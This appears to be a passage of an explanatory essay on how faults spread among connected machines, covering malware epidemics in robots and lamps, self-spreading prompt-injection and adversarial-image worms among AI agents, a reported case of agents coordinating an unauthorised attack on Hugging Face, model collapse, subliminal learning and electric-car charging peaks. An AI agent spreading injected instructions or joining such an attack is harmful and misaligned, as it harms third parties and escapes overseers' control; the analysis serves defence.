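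The contagion threshold is R = 1, where each infected machine infects one other on average. Setting 10 × 0.05 × d = 1 gives d = 2 days, so an operator who cleans infected robots in less than two days on average will end the epidemic, even without preventing any particular infection. If the robots met half as often, the limit would be four days. Patching also lowers R. If a share v of the robots is immune, R falls to R(1 − v), so an infection with an R of 2 dies out once more than half of the robots have the patch.

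R is an average, so an outbreak can die out by chance even when R is 2. In the four-day case, the first robot meets 40 others and has a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of infecting none of them. One incident that doesn't spread is therefore poor evidence that the fleet is below the threshold.

### What the simple model leaves out

The formula assumes that every robot has the same number of contacts. Suppose 95 of every 100 robots meet 5 others a day, and the other 5, which work at a busy depot, meet 105. The average is still 10, but robots with many contacts are more likely to catch the infection and can pass it to more others. The formula should therefore use the average of the squared contacts divided by the average contacts, which here is 575 / 10, or 57.5. If the mixing is otherwise random, the threshold falls from two days to about eight hours. *WiFi Epidemiology* (2007), which modelled malware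 passing between wireless routers in cities, similarly found more infection where routers had more neighbours and the number of neighbours varied more from router to router. It also warns that near the threshold, small differences between cities can produce very different outbreaks.

Place matters as well, because a radio reaches only nearby machines. For moving devices, *The Opportunistic Transmission of Wireless Worms between Mobile Devices* (2008) turns the threshold into a critical density:

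ρ = δ / (2rvp)

Here δ is the rate at which infected devices recover, r is the radio's range, v is the devices' speed and p is again the chance of transmission. A moving device sweeps out a strip 2r wide, so it meets 2rvρ others per unit of time. Substituting 2rvρ for c and 1/δ for d gives R = 1 at exactly this density. If robots have a range of 10 metres, move at one metre a second all day, have a 5% chance of transmission and stay infectious for one day, the threshold is about 12 robots per square kilometre.

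Crowding can also slow an infection, because radios close together interfere with each other and have to take turns transmitting. *Worm Epidemics in Wireless Adhoc Networks* (2007) notes that the standard epidemic model corresponds to an idealised network without this interference. The model also ignores that, late in an outbreak, many contacts are with machines that are already infected.

### Smart lamps

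Devices that stay in one place can connect only to the same few neighbours, so an infection can cross a city only if an unbroken chain of devices, each within range of the next, spans it. The best-known study of this, by Eyal Ronen and colleagues, is *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2017), which examined Philips Hue smart lamps.

Ronen and colleagues showed that the individual steps of an attack worked. A lamp was supposed to accept a new controller only from very close by, but a bug let them take control from much farther away. They also recovered a secret key that the maker used for all lamps of the same kind, so they could create false updates that the lamps accepted as genuine. Help Net Security's *The early IoT gets the worm* reports that they attacked lamps from a car and from an off-the-shelf drone. Silicon UK's *Philips Hue Smart Lightbulbs Hack Can Spread IoT Worm Like Wildfire* calls the result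 a proof-of-concept worm (a worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine). Philips fixed the takeover bug before the paper came out.

Ronen and colleagues calculated how an infection would spread across a city the size of Paris, about 105 square kilometres. They estimated that it would die out if the city had fewer than about 15,000 lamps and spread everywhere if it had more. They thought Paris had almost certainly passed this number already.

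The figure follows from percolation theory, the mathematics of when scattered points join into one large cluster. Points placed at random on a plane do this when each has about 4.5 others within range on average. A lamp with a range of 100 metres covers about 0.031 square kilometres, so an area of 105 square kilometres needs 4.5 × 105 / 0.031, or roughly 15,000 lamps. The threshold is well above one neighbour because a lamp's neighbours are mostly each other's neighbours too, so many of the lamps it reaches are already infected.

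The estimate depends heavily on range. At 50 metres instead of 100, the city would need four times as many lamps, or about 60,000. *Spatial Networks* (2010) puts the range of Wi-Fi routers at 10 to 100 metres, depending on the model and the surroundings, and that difference alone would change the estimate a hundredfold. Real lamps also cluster in buildings, with parks and rivers between them, which makes spread within a block easier and spread across the city harder.

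*Safeguarding the IoT from Malware Epidemics* (2020) proves, for a model of devices and firewalls scattered at random, that a large-scale epidemic becomes impossible above a critical density of firewalls. So a city would need to secure enough of its lamps to stop malware from spreading widely, but not all of them.

### Unitree's robots

On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and the humanoid G1 and H1 robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot through the link that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. The robots relied on the same built-in secret keys, and their set-up software ran commands it should have rejected. In *CVE-2025-35027*, Spain's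 cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the severity of one of the weaknesses as 7.3 out of 10, or "high".

Makris and Finisterre published an attack that makes a robot restart. They called the flaw it exploits "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could search for others nearby and take them over without human help. They inferred this from the flaw and did not demonstrate one robot infecting another. The inference is reasonable, because the robots have Bluetooth radios and any computer with such a radio could carry out the attack.

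Whether an infection keeps spreading depends on how owners configure and patch their robots, as TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out. It also depends on how often the robots meet. The only Unitree robot in a neighbourhood has almost no contacts, so R (the average number of robots each infected robot infects) is close to zero there, however easy transmission is. A robot has more contacts in a laboratory or warehouse with twenty of them, or at a trade fair, from which robots can carry an infection home to different cities.

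The number of days a robot stays infectious may be the more worrying term in the formula. Makris said that an attacker could stop a robot from installing new software without its owner noticing. Operators normally end an infection by sending a fix, but if the robots couldn't install it, somebody would have to clean each one by hand.

The researchers first contacted the maker, Unitree, in May, but by July it had stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, the company said that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to use isolated Wi-Fi networks and switch off Bluetooth, which prevents all contacts by this route.

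An infection could pass between these robots only because they share the flaw, so such a worm could infect far fewer robots in a group from ten makers.

### One image and a million agents

An infection can spread without exploiting a software bug. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a single picture to spread harmful behaviour through simulated agents. Each agent ran a model that handles both text and images, mostly LLaVA-1.5, and kept a small album of recent images. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and stored the image in its own album.

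The researchers altered an image, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an agent that held it in memory would almost always pick it to send, and an agent that looked at it would tend to produce a particular harmful output. The infection thus spread through the agents' normal use of their memories.

Let c be the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that an infected asker infects a healthy partner, and γ the chance per round that an infected agent recovers. Then

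dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term is new infections, which require an infected asker (c) and a healthy partner (1 − c). It is divided by 2 because only half of the agents ask in any round. When c is small, the infection grows if β > 2γ. This is the same threshold as before, because an infected agent asks in half of the rounds, infects a healthy partner with probability β and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so R = β/(2γ). Above the threshold, the share of infected agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few carried the image at the start.

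In ideal conditions, with β = 1 and no recovery, half of the infected agents ask in each round and each infects its partner. Early on, the number infected therefore grows 1.5-fold per round. Starting from one agent, it reaches about 1.5ᵗ after t rounds, so reaching N agents takes about

t = ln N / ln 1.5

The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the population, so making the population a thousand times larger adds ln 1,000 / ln 1.5, or about 17 rounds, whether it grows from a thousand agents to a million or from a million to a billion. Gu and colleagues give about 14 for the increase from a million to a billion, because their formula treats time as continuous. An attacker who could corrupt only one agent per round would need a million rounds to corrupt a million agents.

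In the largest simulation, with a million agents, almost all were infected within 27 to 31 rounds. A caption in the paper describes the infection as starting from one agent, but according to the text, the researchers put the image into 1,024 albums to save computation. Spreading from one agent to 1,024 would take about 17 more rounds, so an infection that started from one agent would probably have needed about 45 to 50 rounds to reach almost all of them. That is still very fast. Simulations of 256 agents did start from one.

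The infection spreads this fast mainly because agents are paired at random, so it can jump anywhere in the population in every round. Suppose instead that the million agents stood in a square of 1,000 by 1,000 and could talk only to the agents next to them. An infection starting in the middle would need about 500 rounds to reach the nearest edge, and a population a thousand times larger would need about 32 times as many rounds. Lamps and delivery robots are much more like this square, while software agents that can message anyone are closer to random pairing.

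The size of an agent's memory also affects the spread. An agent receives a new image only when it answers, in about half of the rounds, so an album with room for two images keeps each one for roughly four rounds. In that time the agent asks about twice, which gives an R of at most about 2. Gu and colleagues found that albums of this size slowed the spread but didn't stop it. In one version of the attack, 90% of the agents were showing the harmful behaviour after about 23 rounds, compared with 17 when albums held ten images. By the same estimate, an album of one image would bring R down to the threshold, but the agent would lose nearly all of its visual memory.

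The basic experiment also gave every agent the same model, so an image that worked on one would probably work on all. When half of the agents ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran another model, InstructBLIP, almost all of both groups still became infected. But the researchers had designed the image for both models, so the result doesn't show how well an infection would spread to a model that the attacker had not prepared for.

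### Worms made of text

In Gu and colleagues' simulation, plain written instructions infected none of the agents. Newer agents seem more vulnerable to text, perhaps because they follow instructions better and can change files on their owner's computer.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker's instructions could spread between agents running OpenClaw, a program that had more than 40,000 active installations. The tests used unmodified copies on an isolated network. The attack leads an agent to save the attacker's text among the instructions it reads whenever it starts, and then to pass the text on to agents it meets. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five language models. The most reliable route was an add-on from the public marketplace, which worked in 82% of attempts and got past the safety reasoning of every model tested. With some adaptation, the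 attack worked about as well on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program.

The 63% success rate is a value for p, the chance that an infection passes from one agent to the next. At that rate, an infection in a single line of agents would get through five steps only about 10% of the time. But if each infected agent meets more than 1.6 new agents on average before somebody cleans it, then R, the average number of agents it infects, is above 1. An agent in a busy group chat could easily meet that many, especially since the infection survives restarts and may last until a person notices it.

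The chains in the experiments reached up to five steps and weakened along the way, mainly because language models reworded the text when they passed it on. Infections that pointed to a fixed web page or a marketplace add-on avoided this problem because each new victim fetched the original. However, removing the shared page or add-on would immediately stop all new infections by that route.

The program already included a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can change, and running the agent inside it stopped the attack completely. But none of the publicly visible configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the critical controls switched on.

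### Defences that spread

Under Gu and colleagues' threshold, a defence must lower β or raise γ until β is no more than 2γ. They left open how to do this in practice. *Cowpox* (2025) proposes raising the recovery rate, γ, with a "cure" sample that agents select over the infected image and pass to each other. The cure spreads through the same contacts as the infection, so the operator doesn't have to run a resource-intensive defence on every agent.

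*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) objects that cures of this kind make the agents' answers more alike and suppress the infection without truly restoring the agents. The first objection matters if the operator wanted many agents in order to get different opinions. These cures also pose a security problem, because they work only if a sample from one agent can displace what others have in memory, which is what an attacker wants to do. A sandbox avoids this problem, but it may prevent an agent from doing some of the work its owner wanted.

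### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents communicating on an unauthorised message board had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Participation seems to have spread from agent to agent, since it rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board after one of them confirmed that a method of breaking in worked.

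However, the evidence doesn't show whether the agents picked up this behaviour from each other or were already disposed to it. About 95% of them ran the same unreleased model, and all were taking the same kind of test, so they may have been equally ready to attack once they knew how. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used AI to label why 100 agents joined in during the busiest hour. The labels, which METR staff did not check in detail, list interest in the test's scoring program for 97 agents but an assignment from another agent for only 25. Perhaps the agents learned how to attack from each other but were mostly willing to do so already. All the agents studied had used the board, so there was no group without contact to compare them with, and the investigators could not run the main model themselves. A direct test would give copies of that model the same technical information,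 without messages from other agents, and count how many used it.

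## What happens when systems learn from one another's outputs

Connected machines can cause one another to make mistakes without any harmful code or instructions, even when no output is deceptive and each is useful on its own. This can happen through mutual updating, in which several systems change their models or beliefs in response to one another's outputs. For example, a car may adopt another car's estimate of where a cyclist is, or an operator may train next year's driving model on scenes that this year's model generated.

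Systems that learn from one another's outputs can go wrong in at least four ways. They may become more confident than their evidence allows, accumulate small errors, lose information about rare cases, or keep reacting to each other and never settle.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two robots each measure the distance to a wall in centimetres. Their errors are independent, and each has a variance of 1. If they average their readings, the variance falls to 1/2. The general rule for combining independent estimates with variances P₁ and P₂ is

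1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

which here gives 1/P = 1 + 1 = 2. Both robots now hold the same average. If they exchange it and each treats the other's copy as a fresh measurement, the rule gives 1/P = 2 + 2 = 4, or a variance of 1/4. But averaging two identical numbers gives the same number again, so the real variance is still 1/2. After ten exchanges, the robots' software would expect a typical error of 0.03 cm when it is really about 0.7 cm.

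A machine can receive back data that it sent earlier, which *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) calls double counting or rumour propagation. Two robots could easily notice this, but it is harder to notice among fifty, where the data may return through several others, mixed with their own readings.

Khosravi, Ventura and Basiri (2026), in *Robust Cooperative Localization in Featureless Environments*, simulated two robots. One had a laser scanner, while the other had only wheel sensors and relied on the first for corrections. Of five methods for combining their data, two ignored the correlation between the robots' estimates. When detections were unreliable, these two methods gave an uncertainty of about 5 cm, although the actual error was 15 to 20 cm.

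Oddly, the same two methods also located the robots most accurately. With reliable detections, their typical error was 14 or 15 cm, compared with 18 to 22 cm for the other three, so a test of accuracy alone would have favoured them. Each condition had only five runs, so this ranking may be partly luck. The stated uncertainty becomes dangerous when other software relies on it. For example, a robot whose software estimates its position to within 5 cm may try to drive through a gap with 10 cm to spare.

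### Covariance intersection

The most reliable fix is to record the source of each measurement, so that a machine can discard readings it already has. *Resilient and consistent multirobot cooperative localization with covariance intersection* (2021) describes an early method that tracked the correlations fully but required every robot to communicate with every other after each observation. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) reports that such records quickly become impossible to keep on a road where cars, pedestrians and roadside stations all send estimates.

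Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection in 1997 for machines without such records. It gives the two estimates weights that add up to 1:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

Here ω is a number between 0 and 1. When the two robots exchange their average again, P₁ and P₂ are both 1/2, so 1/P = 2ω + 2(1 − ω) = 2 for any ω. The calculated variance stays at 1/2 however often they repeat the exchange. More generally, if neither original estimate understates its error, the combined estimate won't either, whatever the unknown correlation between their errors.

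The drawback is that the formula also gives less weight to new evidence. In the robots' first exchange, when their readings were independent, it gives a variance of 1, as if the other robot's reading had added nothing. Forsling and colleagues explain that the formula yields little gain when two estimates are about equally uncertain in every direction.

Covariance intersection works better when the estimates are precise in different directions. Suppose one car estimates a pedestrian's sideways position with a variance of 1 and distance with a variance of 4, and a car on the cross street has the reverse. With equal weights (ω = 1/2), covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.6 in both directions. The total variance falls from 5 to 3.2, though the rule for independent estimates would reduce it to 1.6. Funk and colleagues close some of this gap by using whatever is known about which estimates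 are independent.

### Copying choices without the evidence

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described a related human failure, the information cascade, in which people decide one after another and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them.

Suppose each driver in a long line has a private hint about which of two routes is faster, and each hint is right 70% of the time. Drivers can see which routes those ahead took, weigh the evidence correctly, and follow their own hint if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two go left, a third driver whose hint favours the right should still go left, because two hints outweigh one. Every later driver should do the same, so their hints have no effect. The chance that, from some point on, every driver takes the slower route is about 16%, whereas a majority vote among 100 hints would almost never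 pick it.

Unlike the two robots, these drivers reason correctly. The fourth driver can work out that the third driver's choice reveals nothing new, and so should be no more confident because of it. The problem in a cascade is that real evidence goes unused. Sharing their hints would therefore help the drivers, but covariance intersection would not, because it guards against double counting, which adds evidence that doesn't exist.

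### Errors that add up along a chain

In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote news articles, and by the eighth rewrite under 60% of the answers to questions about the articles were still correct. The instructions for the rewrites ranged from "Strictly Factual" to a version for teenagers, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The overall figure doesn't show whether an answer was wrong because a rewrite had changed a fact or because it had left the fact out, as a humorous version may well do. No model learned during the experiment, so it tests how errors pass between systems but not what happens when the systems then train on them.

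GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and current models may preserve more, but later tests still find losses. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Amr Mohamed and colleagues had language models translate texts repeatedly between languages and found that distortions accumulated, although careful instructions reduced them. In the *AgentWorm* tests of 2026, the models weakened the attackers' text by rewording it along the chain. These tasks are too different from the news articles to show whether newer models would do better than 60%.

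How quickly errors build up depends on whether they are in the same direction. Suppose 25 cars in a line each work out their position from the car in front, with an error of 10 cm each time. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the last car is typically out by 10 × √25 = 50 cm. If every car's estimate is 10 cm too short, the last car is out by 2.5 metres. Cars running the same model are more likely to make errors in the same direction, so a chain of identical machines can build up more error than a chain of assorted ones. If one car corrects its position using an outside reference, such as a known landmark, the cars behind it no longer inherit the error built up ahead of it.

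Connected cars can pass position errors to one another. If one car is wrong about its own location, a pedestrian it reports may appear two metres from where the receiving car detects them, and the receiving car's software may register two people. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) calls these ghost objects and reports that noisy sensors make them a much bigger problem. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) finds that shared data can add many false detections unless it is highly accurate. However, in the 2026 study, shared data gave the cars a substantially better picture than their own sensors alone, even when the sensors were very noisy, so stopping the sharing would probably be a mistake.

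### Model collapse

When a model trains on another model's output, it may also see less variety than the original data contained. In a simple example, someone draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance 1 and fits a new bell curve to them. They then draw 100 numbers from the new curve, fit another, and so on.

A common fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve under which the 100 numbers would be most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. This tends to be slightly too small, because the numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With n numbers, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n in each generation. With n = 100, the expected variance after t generations is

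0.99ᵗ

which reaches one half at about t = 69. With 1,000 numbers in each generation, it would take about 693.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes this bias, but the curve still narrows. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with this correction, the variance tends to zero with probability 1. The average variance over many runs stays at 1 only because the variance becomes enormous in a few of them.

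Model collapse is the process by which models degrade as they learn from other models' outputs. At first the models lose information about the tails, the rare cases at the edges of the data. Later their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

Rare cases disappear first because a sample can easily miss them. If one traffic scene in 10,000 contains an overturned lorry, a set of 10,000 generated scenes has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained only on a set with none would have no example to learn from, and neither would later models trained only on its outputs.

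Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. Each generation trained on text the previous one produced. The models became worse at predicting real text, but only slightly if each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the models that kept some original data also trained for ten passes instead of five. The researchers generated the text with a method that favours likely continuations, which probably reduced its variety from the start. The model was also weak to begin with. The first generation, trained only on real text, described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century".

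### Whether keeping real data prevents collapse

Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), objected that people don't usually delete old data when a new model comes out. They found that collapse no longer occurred if generated data accumulated alongside the real data.

The case of fitting a line to noisy points shows why. If each generation replaces all the data, its error adds to the errors before it, so after n generations the expected squared error is n times what it was after the first. If each generation's data joins a growing pile, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the pile and adds about 1/i² as much error. The total is then

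1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the original error. However long the series gets, it stays below π²/6, or about 1.64.

Fresh real data helps too, even in small amounts. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies the mixing of real and generated data in diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. In the bell-curve example, if 10 of the 100 numbers in every generation come from the original curve, the expected variance settles at about 0.95 instead of falling to zero. Rare cases benefit less, because new ones can appear only in the tenth of each sample that is real.

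Since then, the dispute has mostly concerned the conditions under which collapse occurs. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept and how the amount of data changes over time. It also cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only if the learning problem meets certain mathematical conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) holds that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse. By contrast, *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a theoretical model in which generations that learn from generated data can stabilise, though its networks are much simpler than those in use.

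Some of this disagreement is about the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for a model that does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. Accumulation can avoid collapse in the first sense and still lead to it in the second. In the line-fitting example, the error never exceeds 1.64 times its starting value, but it would have fallen towards zero with the same amount of real data. The second sense is the relevant one for an operator deciding whether to generate more scenes or record more driving.

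### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Generated data can also affect a model in ways that are hard to detect by reading the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and trained a second model, the student, on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the teacher's more often than it had before the training.

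The effect generally appeared only if teacher and student had the same starting point, meaning the same or very similar initial weights. Cloud and colleagues gave a proof that explains why this matters, and a simple version takes a few lines. Suppose both models start with the same weights and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

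Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. So the student's weights move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, even if the outputs have nothing to do with animals. A student with different initial weights has a different J, and the argument fails. The proof covers only one small step and a trait that is in the teacher's weights, so it fits a teacher that merely follows an instruction less exactly.

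Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that traits pass reliably in this way. LoRA is a low-compute training method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. In the open models they tested, the effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The effect, which looks real but fragile, also depended on the text that preceded each question. One student model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in up to 50% of answers when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training, but never in much more than 13% without them. However, Nief and colleagues could not check how training works in the OpenAI models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably.

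The cars in a fleet share a starting point by design, and an operator that trained a new version on the old version's outputs would nearly meet these conditions. Nobody seems to have tested whether a driving model can pick up a habit this way.

### Learners that chase each other

When two systems learn from each other at the same time, their behaviour may never settle. In the game of matching pennies, two programs each show heads or tails, and program A wins if the coins match while B wins if they differ. If each program always plays whatever would have beaten the other's last move, they cycle through all four combinations of heads and tails indefinitely.

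| Round | A shows | B shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | A |
| 2 | heads | tails | B |
| 3 | tails | tails | A |
| 4 | tails | heads | B |
| 5 | heads | heads | A |

Round 5 is the same as round 1, so the cycle repeats forever. If B always showed heads, A would learn the right answer at once and keep it. But B is also learning, so it changes what it does in response to A's moves, which in turn changes A's best move. More experience would improve A's estimates against a fixed opponent, but here old experience goes out of date.

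The only stable solution is for both programs to choose at random with equal chances, and learning in small steps doesn't lead there either. Let x and y be the amounts by which A's and B's chances of showing heads exceed one half. If both programs shift their chances a little in the direction that pays, then in each round

x becomes x + hy, and y becomes y − hx

where h is the size of the step. The new value of x² + y² is 1 + h² times the old one, so the programs circle the solution and slowly drift away from it. With h = 0.1, their distance from it doubles in about 140 rounds.

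Hammond and colleagues describe the same problem in Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. A single agent using it will find the best policy under modest conditions, but several agents with partly conflicting goals may keep cycling through policies instead. In some models, chaotic behaviour, in which small initial differences lead to very different outcomes, becomes the norm as the number of agents grows. Most of this research uses small abstract games, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in the leading AI systems of early 2025.

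Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict, while two cars at a junction both benefit from avoiding a crash. Fairly mild competition can also cause cycles. Suppose two taxi companies serve an airport and a station, and each sends its spare cars to the place the other avoided yesterday. If both were at the airport yesterday, both go to the station today and return to the airport tomorrow. If they took turns to adjust, one would move to the station and the other would stay at the airport. Smart chargers that respond to the same electricity price can overshoot together in a similar way.

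If the cars don't update their weights while driving, the behavior each fleet is learning to respond to changes only when an operator sends out an update. A cycle of two fleets adapting to each other could then take months and look like a series of unrelated faults.

### When outcomes correct the machines

A delivery robot that expects a clear path and hits a bollard gets new evidence from outside the network, whereas a language model can rewrite an article about a bridge repeatedly without getting any new evidence about the bridge. Outside evidence can expose overconfidence, stop errors from building up and bring lost cases back into the data. It helps less when two learners keep adapting to each other in cycles, because each learner's outcomes change when the other adapts.

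The evidence for these effects in physical machines is uneven. Double counting makes simulated robots overconfident, and the same arithmetic applies to any sensors that exchange estimates. Research on connected cars provides evidence of ghost objects. The observed cases of model collapse that *SynthSentry* (2026) lists involve images, code and language. The evidence on subliminal learning comes mainly from language models, and the evidence on moving targets mainly from abstract games. Applying these last three findings to a fleet is therefore an inference. It is reasonable for an operator that trains heavily on generated scenes or an older model's labels, but weaker for one that trains mostly on fresh recordings with independent checks.

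Fresh recordings also need independent labels, which people supplied in the 96-robot study. If the old driving model labels the new recordings instead, the next model may learn the old model's mistakes, even when it trains on a large amount of real data.

Outcomes also correct only the beliefs that machines test. Suppose one taxi wrongly reports that a street is flooded, and the whole fleet avoids the street because of the shared map. No car then records that the street is dry, so the report may stay on the map until it expires or a person checks. If a flooded street is marked as dry, the mistake is corrected much sooner, because the next car to take that street encounters the water.

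## How machines affect one another through roads and power grids

A car that detects water on a street marked dry corrects the map, but it also blocks the street for the cars behind it. Physical coupling, the link through a shared road or power grid, can also make machines act at the same time even when they have no information about one another. If 10,000 chargers receive the same electricity price and each waits for the cheapest hour, they all switch on together, and the cable they share has to carry their combined load.

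### One cheap hour

Suppose 100,000 electric cars each need one hour of charging a night at 7 kilowatts. If they all charge in the cheapest hour, they draw 700 megawatts, compared with 100 megawatts if the charging is spread evenly over seven hours. The cars take the same energy either way, but charging in the same hour requires cables and transformers that can carry seven times as much power.

Suppose that, when no cars are charging, electricity costs almost the same in each of the seven hours from midnight, with each hour slightly more expensive than the one before, and that 700 MW of charging makes any hour the most expensive of the night. Each charger now learns from past prices by picking the hour that was cheapest the day before. They all charge at midnight on Monday, so they all choose 1 a.m. on Tuesday, return to midnight on Wednesday, and keep alternating. A longer memory doesn't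 help. If each charger instead picks the hour with the lowest average price so far, the peak moves to 2 a.m. on Wednesday and 3 a.m. on Thursday, but it is still 700 MW every night.

The peak stays high because all the chargers adjust at once, like the two taxi companies that kept swapping between the airport and the station. If a random tenth of the chargers chose their hour again each day and the rest kept theirs, the peak would eventually settle at about 134 MW.

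Many electricity markets set prices a day ahead, so real chargers can often use tomorrow's prices instead of predicting them from yesterday's. The outcome then depends on whether tomorrow's prices already reflect the charging they will cause.

### Shadow peaks

*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which cheaper off-peak charging moved cars into the off-peak hours but created new and larger "shadow peaks" there. According to a review by Hirth (2026), *Smart charging without rebound peaks*, the experiment followed 202 car owners in Alberta, Canada, from July to December 2023, and offered some of them 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home in certain hours, mostly at night. The researchers then assigned the cars in groups of ten to imaginary transformers with limits of 12 to 24 kW. Off-peak overloads rose by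 133%, and overloads across all hours more than doubled. Managed charging, in which someone other than the owner controls the timing, halved them.

These percentages depend partly on the limits the researchers chose, since two cars charging at 7 kW each already exceed 12 kW. But Hirth found six studies using field data from various countries, and five reported a new peak. In the Danish data, 76% of the overloads fell at night, when prices and other demand are low, and some loads were 50% above the transformer's rating. The exception was a trial at public charging stations in Utrecht, where price-based charging cut the share of time that transformers were congested from 1.6% to 1.3%. The operator had capped charging in the cheap periods to avoid a delayed peak.

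### Whether the price corrects itself

Simulations can test far more cars than the field studies had. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of running electric cars and heat pumps in a model of a rural German network, where one transformer supplies 99 connections. In the main winter case, 30% of the connections have an electric car, 30% have a heat pump and 30% have solar panels.

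| How the cars and heat pumps run | Highest load, as a share of the transformer's rating |
|---|---|
| No electric cars or heat pumps | 37.9% |
| Each car starts at its own random time around 6 p.m. | 78.5% |
| All cars start at 6 p.m. or on arrival | 137.6% |
| Each device minimises its own electricity cost | 253.2% |
| One central plan minimises the peak | 37.9% |

When each device used electricity at the cheapest times, the peak was more than three times as high as with random starting times, and nearly twice as high as when all the cars started charging at 6 p.m. or on arrival. Adding a network fee that was low between midnight and 6 a.m. mostly changed when the peak occurred. The week's highest peak fell within those hours in 99 of 104 weeks, compared with 53 without the fee, and was still at least 90% as high as without the fee.

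Hein and colleagues deliberately made the heat pumps identical and oversized, which encourages them to run together. They also took electricity prices from past records, so charging could not affect them. Hirth argues that using past prices, as 34 of the 38 simulation studies in his review also did, greatly overstates the danger. One village can't change a national price, but when millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, that hour's price rises until other hours are just as cheap, and the cars spread out.

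One simulation covered 100 German households, half of them with electric cars that charge according to price. Peak local electricity demand rose by 260% when prices were fixed, but by only 5% when prices responded to demand. Both figures adjust for the extra electricity the cars use. Without that adjustment, the 5% rise would be about 25%.

A short derivation shows why the effect is so large. Picture national demand, minus wind and solar power, dipping at night in a V whose sides slope by r gigawatts (GW) per hour. Flexible devices fill the dip as water would. If they need E gigawatt-hours (GWh) in total, the filled triangle has depth D, width 2D/r and area D²/r = E, so the national charging peak is D = √(rE). A local grid with a share s of the flexible demand therefore has a charging peak of

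s × √(rE)

which is the formula in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks in the local grid* (2026). With r = 4 and E = 100, the devices draw at most 20 GW and charge over ten hours. Four times the energy would only double the peak. But the local peak is proportional to s, so a street with three times its proportional share of the devices has three times the charging peak.

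Hirth's results show the same weakness. When only a quarter of the country's local grids had so many cars, the peak in those grids rose by 78% even though prices responded. *Scaling Demand-Side Flexibility Through Dynamic Tariffs* (2026) describes a related problem at a Danish substation that is short of reserve capacity for roughly 300 hours a year. A single national price mostly doesn't reflect congestion at that substation, because it depends on supply and demand across the whole system.

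His model also assumes that electricity retailers correctly predict how their customers' cars will respond and bid accordingly, though he mentions anecdotal evidence that they currently don't. In an earlier German simulation by Lilienkamp and colleagues, which he reviews, prices did respond, but up to 7.8 GW of charging still had to be held back to protect transformers. The 5% rise therefore seems to apply to a market with accurate forecasts and evenly distributed cars. A rich suburb where residents buy electric cars early could see results closer to those for fixed prices.

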